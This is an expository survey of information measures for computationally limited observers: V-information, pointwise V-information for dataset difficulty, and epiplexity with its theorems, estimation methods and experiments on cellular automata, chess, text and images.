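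Processing can raise Bayesian mutual information by putting data into a form that suits the agent's prior. This advantage may disappear as the agent sees more data. Pimentel and Cotterell proved that under standard conditions, Bayesian mutual information approaches ordinary mutual information as the data grow, provided the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers. If it is not, the limit is the V-information for the family of those possibilities. On this view, information is easier to extract when Bayesian mutual information rises faster with the amount of data.

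They plotted such curves for four languages, with training sets ranging from one example to a whole annotated collection. When predicting how words in an English sentence depend on one another, BERT and two related models, including ALBERT, gave negative information at first, because a probe with hundreds of inputs and few examples fits chance patterns. The simpler fastText gave positive information from the start. With enough English data, ALBERT made the most information available. For predicting parts of speech, even fixed random numbers assigned to each word slowly approached fastText with more training data, as the theory predicts for codes that identify the same words.

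### Difficulty, one example at a time

V-information is an average, so it can conceal great differences between examples. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, defined a version for a single input x with the correct answer y:

PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

Here g′ is the best predictor in V with the input, and g is the best without it. In practice, one fine-tunes the same model twice, on the real inputs to get g′ and on blank inputs to get g. If there are three equally common answers, g gives each a probability of one third. If g′ gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, the pointwise V-information is 1.4 bits. If g′ gives it only 5%, the value is −2.7 bits, because g′ predicts that example worse than g does. The V-information is the average of the pointwise values over all examples.

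Ethayarajh and colleagues studied what makes a test hard for a model. They used models such as BERT and GPT-2 and three sets of English sentences. SNLI and MultiNLI ask whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical. For BERT, SNLI held the most usable information and CoLA the least. The examples BERT got right averaged more usable information than those it got wrong, by 3.03 bits in SNLI, 2.87 in MultiNLI and 2.45 in CoLA. In all three sets, mistakes began to appear below about 0.5 bits. With three equally common answers, 0.5 bits means the model gives the correct answer a probability of 47%, which is about the level below which it can rate another answer as more likely.

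Some of the hardest examples had wrong labels. "Cynthia chewed", which CoLA marks as ungrammatical, is near the bottom of the dataset's list. Its value of −3.5 bits means that with the sentence as input, BERT gave that label less than a tenth of the probability it would have given without the sentence. The rankings of SNLI examples were similar across models, with correlations above 0.80, but the correlations for CoLA were between 0.40 and 0.65, so difficulty on CoLA depends more on the model.

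The same method can find shortcuts in a test. Zhang and colleagues kept only the words that both sentences in each SNLI pair shared. From these words alone, the T5 model could extract 0.289 bits about the answer, compared with 0.969 from the full text, although overlap should not settle whether one sentence implies another. In a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, a list of offensive words supplied 0.563 of the 0.649 usable bits, so a model could do well on this test with little more than that list.

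### Uses in 2026

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) applied the measure to text that sellers write for machines as well as people, using more than six million product listings from Etsy, an online marketplace. The study had one language model, GPT-5-mini, select or pass over each listing, and sampled equal numbers of both outcomes so that the decision had an entropy of 1 bit. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was then fine-tuned to predict the decision from the listing's text. Listings from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 contained 0.645 bits of usable information about the decision. Later listings contained 0.143 bits more, which is 40% of the largest possible increase. A survey found no comparable rise for human readers, with an estimated change of −0.015 bits and a margin of error that includes zero.

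More usable information makes the machine's decision more predictable, whether the decision is to select or to reject. The increase need not come from listings being easier to read, because newer listings may contain different facts, which can also raise mutual information. When Frey and Ethayarajh had a model rephrase old listings without changing the facts, usable information rose by only 0.018 bits, so wording alone seems to explain little of the increase. The data are observational, and they do not claim to have shown that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers intended it.

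Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use the measure to compare neural networks. One way to do so is stitching, in which an engineer connects the early layers of one network to the final layers of another through an adapter. Almudévar and Ortega consider the family that consists of the final layers by themselves and the final layers preceded by any permitted adapter. For this family, they prove that the extra loss from stitching is the usable information that the second network's representation has beyond the first's. (If stitching lowers the loss, this amount is zero.)

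Two representations may therefore be equivalent for one family of predictors but not for another. If one is a rotated copy of the other, final layers fitted to the original orientation may fail on the copy, but an adapter that can rotate its input removes the difference. In terms of the closure condition, that adapter brings the rotation inside V. Stitching also has to work in both directions, because when a layer discards information, the forward adapter is easy but a backward one may not exist.

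### The cost of finding the predictor

V-information measures how well the best predictor in V would do, but not how much computation it takes to find that predictor. Suppose a sender encrypts every message with the same 128-bit key, and V contains all neural networks of some size large enough to decrypt a message and read it. One of these networks has the right key built into its weights, so the encrypted text has as much V-information about the message's topic as that network can use. But if the cipher has no weakness, an eavesdropper can find that network only by searching through up to 2^128 keys. Xu and colleagues get nearly zero V-information in their encryption example because their V contains only language-processing functions that cannot decrypt.

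Finding the best predictor can be infeasible even with plenty of data. Extend the exclusive-or example to 1,000 random bits, and let Y indicate whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of 1s, with noise flipping the answer 10% of the time. Let V contain constant predictors and, for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, one predictor that assigns 90% probability to the answer its subset implies. The V-information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. About 400,000 examples are enough to guarantee that every predictor's average loss on the sample is within 0.1 bits of its true loss, so V-information is easy to estimate by the standard of Xu and colleagues' theorem. But no known method can find the best of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subset predictors in a feasible time. Bayesian mutual information does not capture this difficulty, since it accounts for the number of examples but not for the computation the agent needs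 to update its beliefs.

The objection matters little for simple families. Training a logistic probe is a convex problem with no false minima, so ordinary methods come close to the best predictor with little computation. Hewitt and colleagues used probes of this kind, and they state that V-information does not measure how many examples a probe needs. For large neural networks, Zhang and colleagues and Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that training may not find the best member of the family. Published figures then depend on the training method as well as on V. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw this when they trained four models on SNLI for ten rounds. Although the families and the data stayed the same, the estimated V-information had fallen to its lowest point by the end, while accuracy had barely dropped, because the models had become less certain of correct answers.

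Enlarging V to avoid the odd result for exclusive-or makes the problem worse. A network with two hidden units can compute exclusive-or, so if V contains all such networks, the V-information is 1 bit from the start, and the work of training a network to compute it is not counted. Work on epiplexity in 2026 introduced a bound that also counts training.

Self-improvement within a fixed design is a search through a fixed family of predictors. AlphaZero's network kept the same architecture while self-play changed its weights, and the family of all networks with that architecture already contained the final, superhuman version. For that family, the V-information that a board position held about the best move therefore stayed the same throughout training.

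## Epiplexity, 2026, its definition and theorems

While AlphaZero trains, the V-information in a board position stays the same, but the contents of the network's weights change. In a January 2026 paper, revised in March, Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure of how much information a model has to contain, which they call epiplexity, from "epistemic complexity". It is the length in bits of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a time limit. The total includes the model itself, so a larger model reduces the total only if it shortens the rest of the description by more than it adds. This calculation comes from minimum description length, an older method for choosing between models.

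### Minimum description length

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced minimum description length in 1978. To describe data x, one first writes down a model H, which takes L(H) bits, and then encodes x using the probabilities that the model assigns, which takes log₂(1/P(x|H)) bits. The preferred model is the one with the lowest total:

L(x) = min [L(H) + log₂ (1/P(x|H))].

Suppose a factory records one bit for each of a million products, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fault, and a tenth of the products are faulty. A model that treats every bit as a coin flip is very short, but encoding the record with it takes 1,000,000 bits. A model that assigns a 90% probability to a pass needs perhaps 20 more bits to state that figure, and the encoding shrinks to 469,000 bits. A model that contains the entire record leaves nothing to encode, but the model itself takes a million bits. If exactly every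 tenth product is faulty, a model with that rule might need 100 extra bits and would also leave nothing to encode, so its total would be the smallest of the four.

The result depends on the language the models are written in. If the models are programs, the choice of programming language changes the lowest total by at most a constant, as with Kolmogorov complexity.

### Two parts of a time-limited description

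Finzi and colleagues apply the method to a random variable X, which usually stands for a whole dataset, and allow only programs that finish within a time limit T. Within that limit, a program P must be able to return the probability P(x) of a given string x, and also use random bits to produce sample strings with exactly those probabilities. Most language models can do both, because they assign probabilities to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

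Let P* be the permitted program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over X. If several programs tie, P* is the shortest of them. The epiplexity of X is the length of this program, and the time-bounded entropy is the average length of the encoding:

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

Both also have conditional versions, in which the program receives one variable, such as an image, and predicts only the other, such as its label. *Compositional Objectives* (September 2026) uses these definitions unchanged.

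The sum of the two parts is at least the Shannon entropy H(X), because no code can be shorter than that on average. For strings of n bits, the sum is at most n + c, because a program of constant length c can always treat every bit as a fair coin flip. A longer time limit cannot raise the sum, since every program that meets the shorter limit also meets the longer one.

The division between the program's length and the length of the data left to encode is less stable than their sum. For example, a program for a fixed string of a million random bits can contain the bits and leave nothing to encode, or treat them as coin flips and leave a million bits to encode. The totals differ only by the length of a few instructions, which varies between programming languages. The string's epiplexity can therefore be close to zero in one language and close to a million bits in another. The theorems of Finzi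 and colleagues avoid this problem because their bounds hold in every language, though the constants differ.

### Noise, alternation and pseudorandom output

A million fair coin flips have a Shannon entropy of a million bits, so no model can encode them in fewer bits on average. A program that assigns heads and tails equal probability reaches this minimum with, say, 100 bits of code. The time-bounded entropy is then about a million bits, and the epiplexity is at most about 100 bits.

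Now let X be 010101… or 101010…, with equal probability, again a million digits long. A program can toss a coin for the first digit and alternate from there. Its code is a little longer than the coin-flip program's, but with this program X takes only 1 bit to encode, so both the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy are small.

Suppose a generator stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million pseudorandom bits. If models only had to produce samples, the generator would be a perfect model, since it is short and fast and its output has the right distribution. But a model must also return the probability of a given string, and to do that the generator would have to determine how many of the 2¹²⁸ seeds produce that string. The coin-flip program can do both, and Finzi and colleagues prove that no permitted program does much better.

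Their proof turns a model into a series of tests. Test t accepts a string if the model encodes it in at least t bits fewer than its length n. The model's probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ strings can pass, and a truly random string passes with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. If no efficient test has an advantage above ε against the generator, the generator's output passes with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε. Adding up these chances for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on to n − 1 shows that the model saves less than 2 + nε bits on average. The time-bounded entropy of the output G(U) for polynomial-time observers therefore satisfies

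n − 2 − nε < H(G(U)) ≤ n + c.

The total is at most n + c bits and the encoding takes up nearly all of it, so the epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. For a million bits and an ε of one in a billion, nε is a thousandth of a bit. Each test contains the model, which may be almost n bits long, so the generator has to resist even tests with a lot of helpful information built in.

The seed has a time-bounded entropy of about 128 bits. The generator therefore raises time-bounded entropy by at least n − k − nε − c, where k is the length of the seed. In this example, that is 999,872 bits before subtracting the small terms nε and c. The heading for this calculation in the paper's appendix also mentions a rise in epiplexity, but the theorem and its proof concern only time-bounded entropy.

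### Models that nobody can find

The result changes if the seed is fixed instead of random. The generator then has only one possible output, and a program that contains the seed can reproduce it and assign it probability 1. The time-bounded entropy drops from a million bits to zero, and the epiplexity rises by at most about 128 bits plus the length of the generator. An observer who does not know the seed sees no difference between the two cases. Their values differ because the definition covers every program that runs fast enough, including programs the observer has no way of finding.

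V-information has a similar weakness, since the best predictor in a family may contain a secret key. Finzi and colleagues argue that V-information limits only the time needed to use a model, whereas their single time limit also covers training. This holds for programs that train a network as they run, the kind Finzi and colleagues use to estimate epiplexity in practice. The definition also allows programs that already contain trained weights. Such a program avoids the training time, but the weights add to its length, so the size of the network counts, unlike in V-information.

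A short secret adds very little to a program's length. For a large archive of English messages encrypted with one fixed 128-bit key, the best program contains the key, even if no observer could find it, because those 128 bits let the program use all the regularities of English. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity for this kind of reason. Epiplexity measures how much structure is available in principle, regardless of how learning happens, while that paper studies the irreversible costs of learning in a finite time.

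### The order of prediction

Shannon's chain rule implies that the total entropy of X and Y is the same whichever is predicted first, but the order can matter a great deal to an observer with limited computation. If a file lists two large primes followed by their product, a program can predict the product by multiplying the primes. If the product comes first, the program has to factor it to predict the primes, which is much harder.

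Finzi and colleagues prove such a difference for a one-way permutation, a one-way function f that maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. Let X be a random n-bit string and let Y = f(X). Then, for every constant c and all sufficiently large n, polynomial-time observers have

H(Y) + H(X|Y) > H(X) + H(Y|X) + c log₂ n.

X and Y are each uniformly random on their own, so H(X) and H(Y) are both within a constant of n. A program can compute Y from X, so H(Y|X) is at most a constant. The difference has to come from H(X|Y).

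We can bound the loss of the best model of X given Y from below by using the model to try to invert f. One sample drawn from the model succeeds with probability p, the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Since f is one-way, the average of p is negligible. The loss is the average of log₂(1/p), which is never less than log₂(1/average p), so it exceeds any fixed multiple of log₂ n once n is large. For example, if no permitted program inverts f more than once in a billion attempts, the loss is at least about 30 bits.

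This proof needs the rule that models can produce samples. Without it, a program could reach zero loss just by checking candidates with f and never find x. The predictors behind V-information can do this. The theorem about generators uses only the rule that models can return probabilities.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of X times the probability of Y given X equals the probability of Y times the probability of X given Y. Finzi and colleagues prove, as a consequence of their theorem, that an efficient model that predicts in both orders and fits the easy direction well must violate this equality for at least one x. The two products then differ by a factor that eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. Their theorem concerns time-bounded entropy, and they have not proved that order changes epiplexity.

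### Transformations with a fast inverse

The classical rule that a short program can add little to a description has a time-limited counterpart, which counts the length of the program's inverse instead. Suppose a transformation g turns X into g(X), and its inverse g⁻¹ is short and fast. Finzi and colleagues state that

MDL_T′(g(X)) ≤ MDL_T(X) + |g⁻¹| + c,

where MDL is the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy, and T′ is T plus the time needed to run g⁻¹.

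The paper does not prove this property, although its appendix proves the main theorems. Half of a proof is easy, because a program can find the probability of a string y in the transformed data by applying g⁻¹ to y and returning the old model's probability for the result. But a model must also produce samples, and the natural way is to draw a string from the old model and apply g to it. The stated time limit allows for g⁻¹ but not for g, so this is possible within the limit only if g is fast too.

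This gap can matter. Let X be half a million random bits followed by half a million zeros, and let g⁻¹ be a one-way permutation. Describing X takes about 500,000 bits. A good model of g(X) would have to produce strings that g⁻¹ maps to strings ending in half a million zeros. If no short, fast program can find such strings except by luck, no permitted model can describe g(X) in close to 500,000 bits, and the stated inequality fails.

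The property does hold if g is also short and fast, provided we add the length of g to the bound and allow time to run g. For example, reversing the order of words in a text can then add only a little to the total. The reversal could still move bits between the two parts, because the bound applies only to their sum.

Finzi and colleagues conclude that transformations with simple, fast inverses are unlikely to produce interesting synthetic data. Avoiding such transformations is not enough, because a pseudorandom generator has no efficient inverse and its output still contains almost no structure that a limited observer can use.

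### How much structure the theorems guarantee

So far, every source whose epiplexity has been proven has had a low value. Finzi and colleagues also prove that if one-way functions exist, so do sources with higher epiplexity, but the guaranteed amount grows only with the logarithm of the data's length.

The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key K to turn each input x into an output F_K(x) that looks random to efficient observers without the key. For a fixed m-bit key, X is a random m-bit input followed by its output, which is slightly more than 4m bits long. A program that contains the key can describe X in about 2m bits, m for the key and m for the input, while a program that treats X as noise needs more than 5m bits.

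Any program that did nearly as well as the one with the key could be used as a test to recognise F_K. Since the function resists such tests, each program can work for only a tiny fraction of the keys. At most about 2m programs are log₂ m bits or shorter, too few to cover the keys. So for nearly every key, the best program is longer than log₂ m bits.

With a key of a million bits, X is about five million bits long, but its guaranteed epiplexity is only about 20 bits. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this is very modest compared with the growth they estimate for natural data. The bound is low because the security assumption requires only that an attacker's advantage be negligible. If the advantage shrank exponentially with key length, the same counting argument would exclude programs up to some fixed fraction of m bits long, and the guaranteed epiplexity would grow in proportion to the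 data.

Even this stronger result would not match the usual idea of learning structure. The structure here is a random key, which an efficient learner generally could not work out from samples without breaking the pseudorandom function. So the proof establishes high epiplexity using data from which a limited observer could learn almost nothing.

It also does not show that computation creates structure. An efficient program that produces X can contain the m-bit key, and that program also provides an exact model, so the epiplexity of X is at most m bits plus a constant. If the program instead picked a new random key each time, its output would look like noise and have nearly constant epiplexity.

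### Conjectures about short generators

Finzi and colleagues believe that a short program can nevertheless produce data with far more epiplexity than its own length. They conjecture that no constants c₁ and c₂ guarantee

S_T₂(G(U)) ≤ |G| + c₁

for every generator G with running time T₁ and every observer with time T₂ > T₁ + c₂. If the conjecture is true, the best model can be longer than the program that made the data by any amount, even when the observer has more time than that program used.

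The conjecture rests on the difference between producing data and predicting it. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a murder mystery that reveals the criminal's name near the end. The writer may have chosen the murderer first and written clues to fit, but a reader who can predict the name must have worked it out from those clues. Similarly, a generator can hide some of its random choices, and a model has to infer them to predict its output.

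With unlimited time, the model could compute the exact probabilities by running G on every seed and counting how often each output appeared, so the epiplexity would be at most |G| plus a constant. With a time limit, trying every seed is usually impossible, and a faster method of inference may need more code. Finzi and colleagues found experimental cases where this appears to happen, but experiments cannot rule out a short, fast method.

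A full proof for polynomial-time observers would also have to settle whether computers can quickly count the solutions to every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, which is an open problem in complexity theory. If they can, a short program could count the seeds behind any output, and the epiplexity would stay within a constant of |G|, as it does with unlimited time.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post explaining the paper, applies the idea to mathematics. A short program can check every possible string and so list all the theorems that Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, accepts. The post suggests that when time is limited, the best model would probably be longer than this program, because it would store results and methods that proofs use repeatedly. This account of what mathematicians learn from their axioms is plausible but, like the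 general conjecture, unproven.

The other unproved claim concerns emergence, in which simple rules produce complicated large-scale behaviour. Finzi and colleagues discuss the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. These rules produce stable blocks, repeating patterns, and small patterns called gliders that travel across the grid.

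Calculating 1,000 steps on a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells takes a billion cell updates. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so an observer who recognises a glider with nothing in its way can place it 250 cells further along its diagonal without calculating the steps between. Using such shortcuts on a whole board saves time but requires a longer program, because the program must include a catalogue of patterns, their speeds and the results of their collisions.

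Finzi and colleagues define emergence by comparing two observers, one with much less computing time than the other. Over one step of the rules, their epiplexities must differ by an amount that stays bounded as the board grows. Over a suitable larger number of steps, the observer with less time must have the higher epiplexity, by an amount that grows without limit. In the Game of Life, both observers could use the exact rules for one step, but only the observer with more time could use them for many. The other would need the catalogue, and Finzi and colleagues expect the number of useful entries to grow with the board.

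The epiplexity paper does not prove that the Game of Life meets its definition. It argues that a proof would be difficult because small changes to the rules can destroy the patterns. Its evidence that anything meets the definition comes from experiments with a simpler system.

The paper explains AlphaZero in a similar way. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, but AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters. The paper concludes that the computation produced the extra information. That would follow if every fast program that played as well had to be long, but none of the paper's theorems rules out a short one.

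### Comparison with pseudoentropy and V-information

Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy both limit a program's running time and count its length, so they can rise for different reasons than pseudoentropy and V-information do.

| Measure | What it limits | What it measures | Meaning of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoentropy | The size of the tests and their advantage | The most entropy the data appear to have | The data look more random |
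| V-information | The family of predictors | How much an input reduces the loss on a chosen target | The target is easier to predict from the input |
| Time-bounded entropy | The model's running time, with its length added to the total | The encoding left over after the best model | The data look more random |
| Epiplexity | The same as for time-bounded entropy | The length of the best model | The best model has to contain more |

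Time-bounded entropy is the closest of the new quantities to pseudoentropy. The proof about generators works for any source with k bits of pseudoentropy, measured by min-entropy, if the tests are powerful enough to run the model. Such a source has time-bounded entropy of at least k − 2 − kε.

The reverse does not hold, because time-bounded entropy can be high when pseudoentropy is low. Given f(x), the input x of a one-way permutation f has essentially no pseudoentropy, but its time-bounded entropy is high because a model must also be able to produce x. A fixed string of random digits also has zero pseudoentropy, since a test can have the string built in without its length being counted, but the length of a two-part description includes the digits, in either the program or the encoding.

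V-entropy, the loss from which V-information is calculated, also resembles time-bounded entropy. If V contains every program that meets the time limit, its V-entropy cannot exceed the time-bounded entropy, because V-entropy is the lowest loss any of these programs achieves, without counting the program's length. V-information is the difference between two such losses, both for predicting a target. Processing that is too simple to raise V-information about a fixed target can still raise time-bounded entropy, which is measured on the processed data themselves.

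Finzi and colleagues want to measure what a model has learned. They object that pseudoentropy and V-entropy, like their own time-bounded entropy, measure only what remains unpredictable. Sophistication, a measure from 1988, separates structure from noise in individual strings, but it doesn't limit computation time, so it cannot treat pseudorandom output as noise.

Epiplexity is defined without a target, so researchers can use it to compare datasets before choosing a task. For the same reason, a high value does not show whether the structure is useful for anything. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of its content, so it does not guarantee better performance on any particular task.

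## Epiplexity, 2026, its measurement and experiments

Computing epiplexity exactly is infeasible because it would require searching every program that finishes within the time limit. Finzi and colleagues search only among neural networks, because networks compress many kinds of data well, and they measure time in arithmetic operations. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and encoding another dataset with it takes about 2N operations per token. For each time limit, they look for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total description. They estimate epiplexity as the number of bits that describe the network, and time-bounded entropy as the number of bits that encode the data.

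The hard part is deciding how many bits describe a trained network. Listing its weights gives far too high a figure. A network with 160 million parameters of 16 bits each takes up about 2.6 billion bits, even if it has learned nothing. A description of how to repeat the training run can be much shorter, and there are two ways to write one.

### The area under the loss curve

In prequential coding, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of training data using the network's predictions. The receiver decodes it, and both train on it, so their networks stay identical. They do the same with every later batch. At the end the receiver has the training data and the trained network, and the total message length is the sum of the losses on each batch as it was sent.

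To isolate the network's share, one subtracts what the same data would cost someone who already had the final network. If Zᵢ is the batch at step i, Pᵢ the network before it trains on that batch, and P_M the final network, the estimate is

Σ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)).

On a graph of loss against training data, this is the area between the curve and the final loss. Suppose three networks each train on a billion symbols, each with 256 possible values, so an untrained network has a loss of 8 bits per symbol. The loss curves here are invented and made of straight lines.

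| Data | Loss during training | Area above the final loss | Bits to encode another billion symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Stays at 8 | 0 | 8 billion |
| Trivial | Falls from 8 to 0 over the first million symbols | 4 million | 0 |
| Structured | Falls from 8 to 3 over the first 10 million, then from 3 to 2 over the other 990 million | 530 million | 2 billion |

Nearly all of the area for the structured data, 495 million bits, comes from the slow decline at the end. The fast drop at the start adds only 35 million.

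The trivial data might be a simple alternation, which a program of perhaps 100 bits could describe. The estimate is 4 million bits because this network needed a million symbols to learn the pattern. A network that learned half as fast would double the estimate. Trying many networks and keeping the one with the shortest total description reduces this effect, but the estimate is still limited by the best network tried.

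Finzi and colleagues call the method a heuristic for two reasons. First, the subtraction should use the lengths of the shortest possible descriptions, but the two message lengths are only upper bounds on those, so their difference can be too high or too low. Second, the subtraction relies on the chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity, which implies that a program of roughly the right length exists, but that program might run for far longer than the time limit allows.

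### A student that learns from a teacher

Requential coding avoids both problems by never sending the real data. A teacher network trains on that data, and a student network trains only on samples that the teacher generates. The sender and receiver each have a copy of the student. The sender has to tell the receiver which samples the teacher drew, and with relative entropy coding this takes few bits when the student's predictions are close to the teacher's.

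Sending each sample takes about as many bits as the relative entropy between teacher and student. Suppose the teacher gives heads a probability of 90% and the student gives it 50%. Reporting a flip directly would take 1 bit, but sending a sample from the teacher's coin takes 0.53 bits on average, plus an overhead that is negligible when many symbols are sent together. Once the student also gives heads 90%, further samples take almost no bits. On random data, the two networks' predictions barely differ, so the number of bits per sample stays near zero from the start.

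The sum of these code lengths is the length of an actual message from which the receiver can rebuild the student in a known time. This length plus the length of the encoded data is an upper bound on the total description length. The message length alone is not an upper bound on epiplexity, because a better program might divide the total differently.

Finzi and colleagues found that the message gets shorter if the student learns from an average of the teacher's recent versions, and if the teacher pauses whenever it gets too far ahead. The method takes two to ten times as long as prequential coding. Across ten cellular automata, two kinds of inference puzzle and three natural datasets, the prequential estimate was usually several times larger, but the two methods ranked similar datasets in much the same order. They recommend the prequential method for rough rankings, especially when the loss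 curve from an expensive training run is already available. They warn that the two rankings may not agree on other data.

### Three cellular automata

The first test used data from very short programs. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the new value for each of the eight combinations of these three values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which are known by number.

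Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in current language models, to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. They estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of output and compared three rules.

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel, and every cell holds the value that began 48 places to its left, wrapping around the ends of the row. The networks learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.

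Rule 30 sets a cell to 1 if either its left neighbour is 1 or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1, but not both. The networks made no progress on this rule, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero. Rule 54 flips a cell whenever at least one neighbour is 1, producing small patterns that travel and collide. On this rule, the loss kept falling slowly as computation increased, epiplexity was high, and time-bounded entropy was intermediate.

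These results match the intuition that epiplexity should be low for both simple and random-looking data, but they don't match the definition. A short program can apply rule 30 or rule 54 to the starting row 48 times and predict every cell with certainty. If each token is one cell, this takes 4.8 billion cell updates for the whole dataset, whereas training a network with a million parameters on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁴ operations. The simulation is therefore well within the time limit, so by the definition both rules have almost no epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy once the starting row is given.

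The estimates differ because the networks did not learn the simulation. Finzi and colleagues list their reliance on one architecture and one training method as a source of error, and expect it to make little difference in most cases. For rules 30 and 54, however, the choice of architecture and training method decides the result. They also mention that the definition can be restricted to the models that a given training procedure can reach. The figures are reasonable under that restricted definition, but "random" then means random to a transformer trained in this way.

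### When a network finds the short solution

In a second experiment with rule 54, the networks had to predict the row 64 steps ahead. Ordinary networks had to predict it directly, while looped networks first wrote out the rows in between, which gave them a way to find the simulation. Finzi and colleagues included those rows in both the computing time and the length of the description.

With little computation, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Finzi and colleagues think these networks were learning more of the travelling patterns and the results of their collisions. Past a certain budget, networks that wrote out a row every four steps suddenly did better, and both the total description and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Networks that wrote out a row every 8, 16 or 32 steps had no advantage over direct prediction, probably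 because each jump was still hard to predict and the extra rows added overhead.

The successful networks probably learned to apply the rule, which needs a much smaller model than a catalogue of patterns. The experiment is the paper's best evidence that a limited observer may need a longer description than one with more computation. However, the looped networks saw the intermediate rows during training, so they did not discover the simulation from the final rows alone. The test also used only one row length, so it cannot show the unlimited growth that the formal definition of emergence requires.

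Epiplexity can therefore fall when an observer gets more computing power, though Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare for natural data. A program that predicted a photograph by simulating the physics of the scene might be short, but nobody could run it, so in practice the best available description is a longer one.

### Working out what the generator hid

Two experiments tested the conjecture that a model may have to be much longer than the program that produced its data. Both did this by hiding some of the program's choices.

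In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on a random row of 32 cells. They gave networks the starting row with its first few cells missing and trained them to predict the result. Each missing cell doubles the number of possible starting rows, so five missing cells leave 32 candidates. The networks eventually reached the lowest possible loss, one bit per missing cell, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of missing cells, as one would expect if a network ran every candidate through the rule and discarded those that conflicted with the output so far. Estimated epiplexity also rose with the number of missing cells.

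The other experiment could use a method that needs less computation. A Markov chain produces a sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before. A chain with eight symbols has eight lists of probabilities, one for each symbol, giving the chance of each symbol that could come next. Finzi and colleagues drew new lists at random for every sequence, showed the network some of them, and then had it predict 512 symbols. To predict what came after a symbol whose list was missing, the network had to count what had followed that symbol earlier in the sequence.

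Looking up the probabilities is enough when all eight lists are visible, and counting is enough when none are. When some were hidden, the networks' final loss matched the best possible loss from using both methods, and epiplexity was higher than when all or none were hidden. The networks learned to use the visible lists first and to count later. The program that produced the data had every list, so it never counted.

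Both experiments show that predicting data can require a procedure that producing the data did not. They are weaker evidence that the model has to be much longer than the generator, because a programmer could write the search over 32 candidates, or the counting method, in a few lines. The estimates are useful for comparing two versions of a task, since the same kind of network learned both, but they do not measure the shortest program for either.

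The Lorenz equations, a simplified model of air convection, gave a related result. They are chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. Finzi and colleagues rounded the starting state to 10 bits and had networks predict the state after errors would have grown by a factor of e thirty times over. Rounding to 10 bits leaves an error of about one part in 1,000, which reaches full size after about seven of those thirty periods, so the starting state was useless for the prediction. A network that received it had nearly the same loss and epiplexity as one that did not. Even so, the network learned where the system tends to be, and its predicted states roughly reproduced the butterfly-shaped region the system occupies.

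### Chess in two orders

Finzi and colleagues used eight steps of rule 30, which researchers believe is hard to reverse, to test how the order of prediction affects time-bounded entropy. The networks reached the lowest possible loss when they predicted the later row from the earlier one, so they can learn this rule over eight steps, although they failed to learn it over 48. When they predicted the earlier row from the later one, their loss stayed above that minimum at every row length tested.

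To test whether order also affects epiplexity, the paper used chess games from Lichess. One version of the data gave each game's moves and then the final position, while the other gave the final position first. Working out the position from the moves only requires applying each move in turn, but someone who sees the position first has to infer how the game might have reached it. The networks had between 1 million and 160 million parameters and were trained on 5 billion characters.

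Putting the position first gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. The difference disappeared at small budgets, probably because small networks learned only surface patterns that both versions share.

Finzi and colleagues then took a network with 10 million parameters from each version and trained it further on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. In the first, the network had to find the best moves in hard chess puzzles. In the second, it had to sort positions into nine classes according to how far ahead one side was. The chess program Stockfish supplied the correct classes. The two networks did equally well on the puzzles, but the one that had trained with the position first was significantly better at judging positions.

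This fits the hypothesis that data with more epiplexity teach skills that carry over to other tasks, but it also has a simpler explanation. The judging task presents a position and asks for a class, so it begins the same way as the games with the position first. The other network had only seen a position at the end of a list of moves. The puzzles were written as sequences of moves, which is closer to the format with the moves first, but the network trained on that format gained no advantage from the similarity. A fairer test would vary the format of the new tasks separately from the order of the training data.

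### Text, images and video

Finzi and colleagues compared three kinds of natural data (text from web pages, chess games and small greyscale images) with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Each dataset probably had 5 billion tokens, the figure in the main text and appendix, although one caption gives 1 billion. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. In all three, epiplexity was a tiny part of the total information. The images had the most information overall, but more than 99% of it was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

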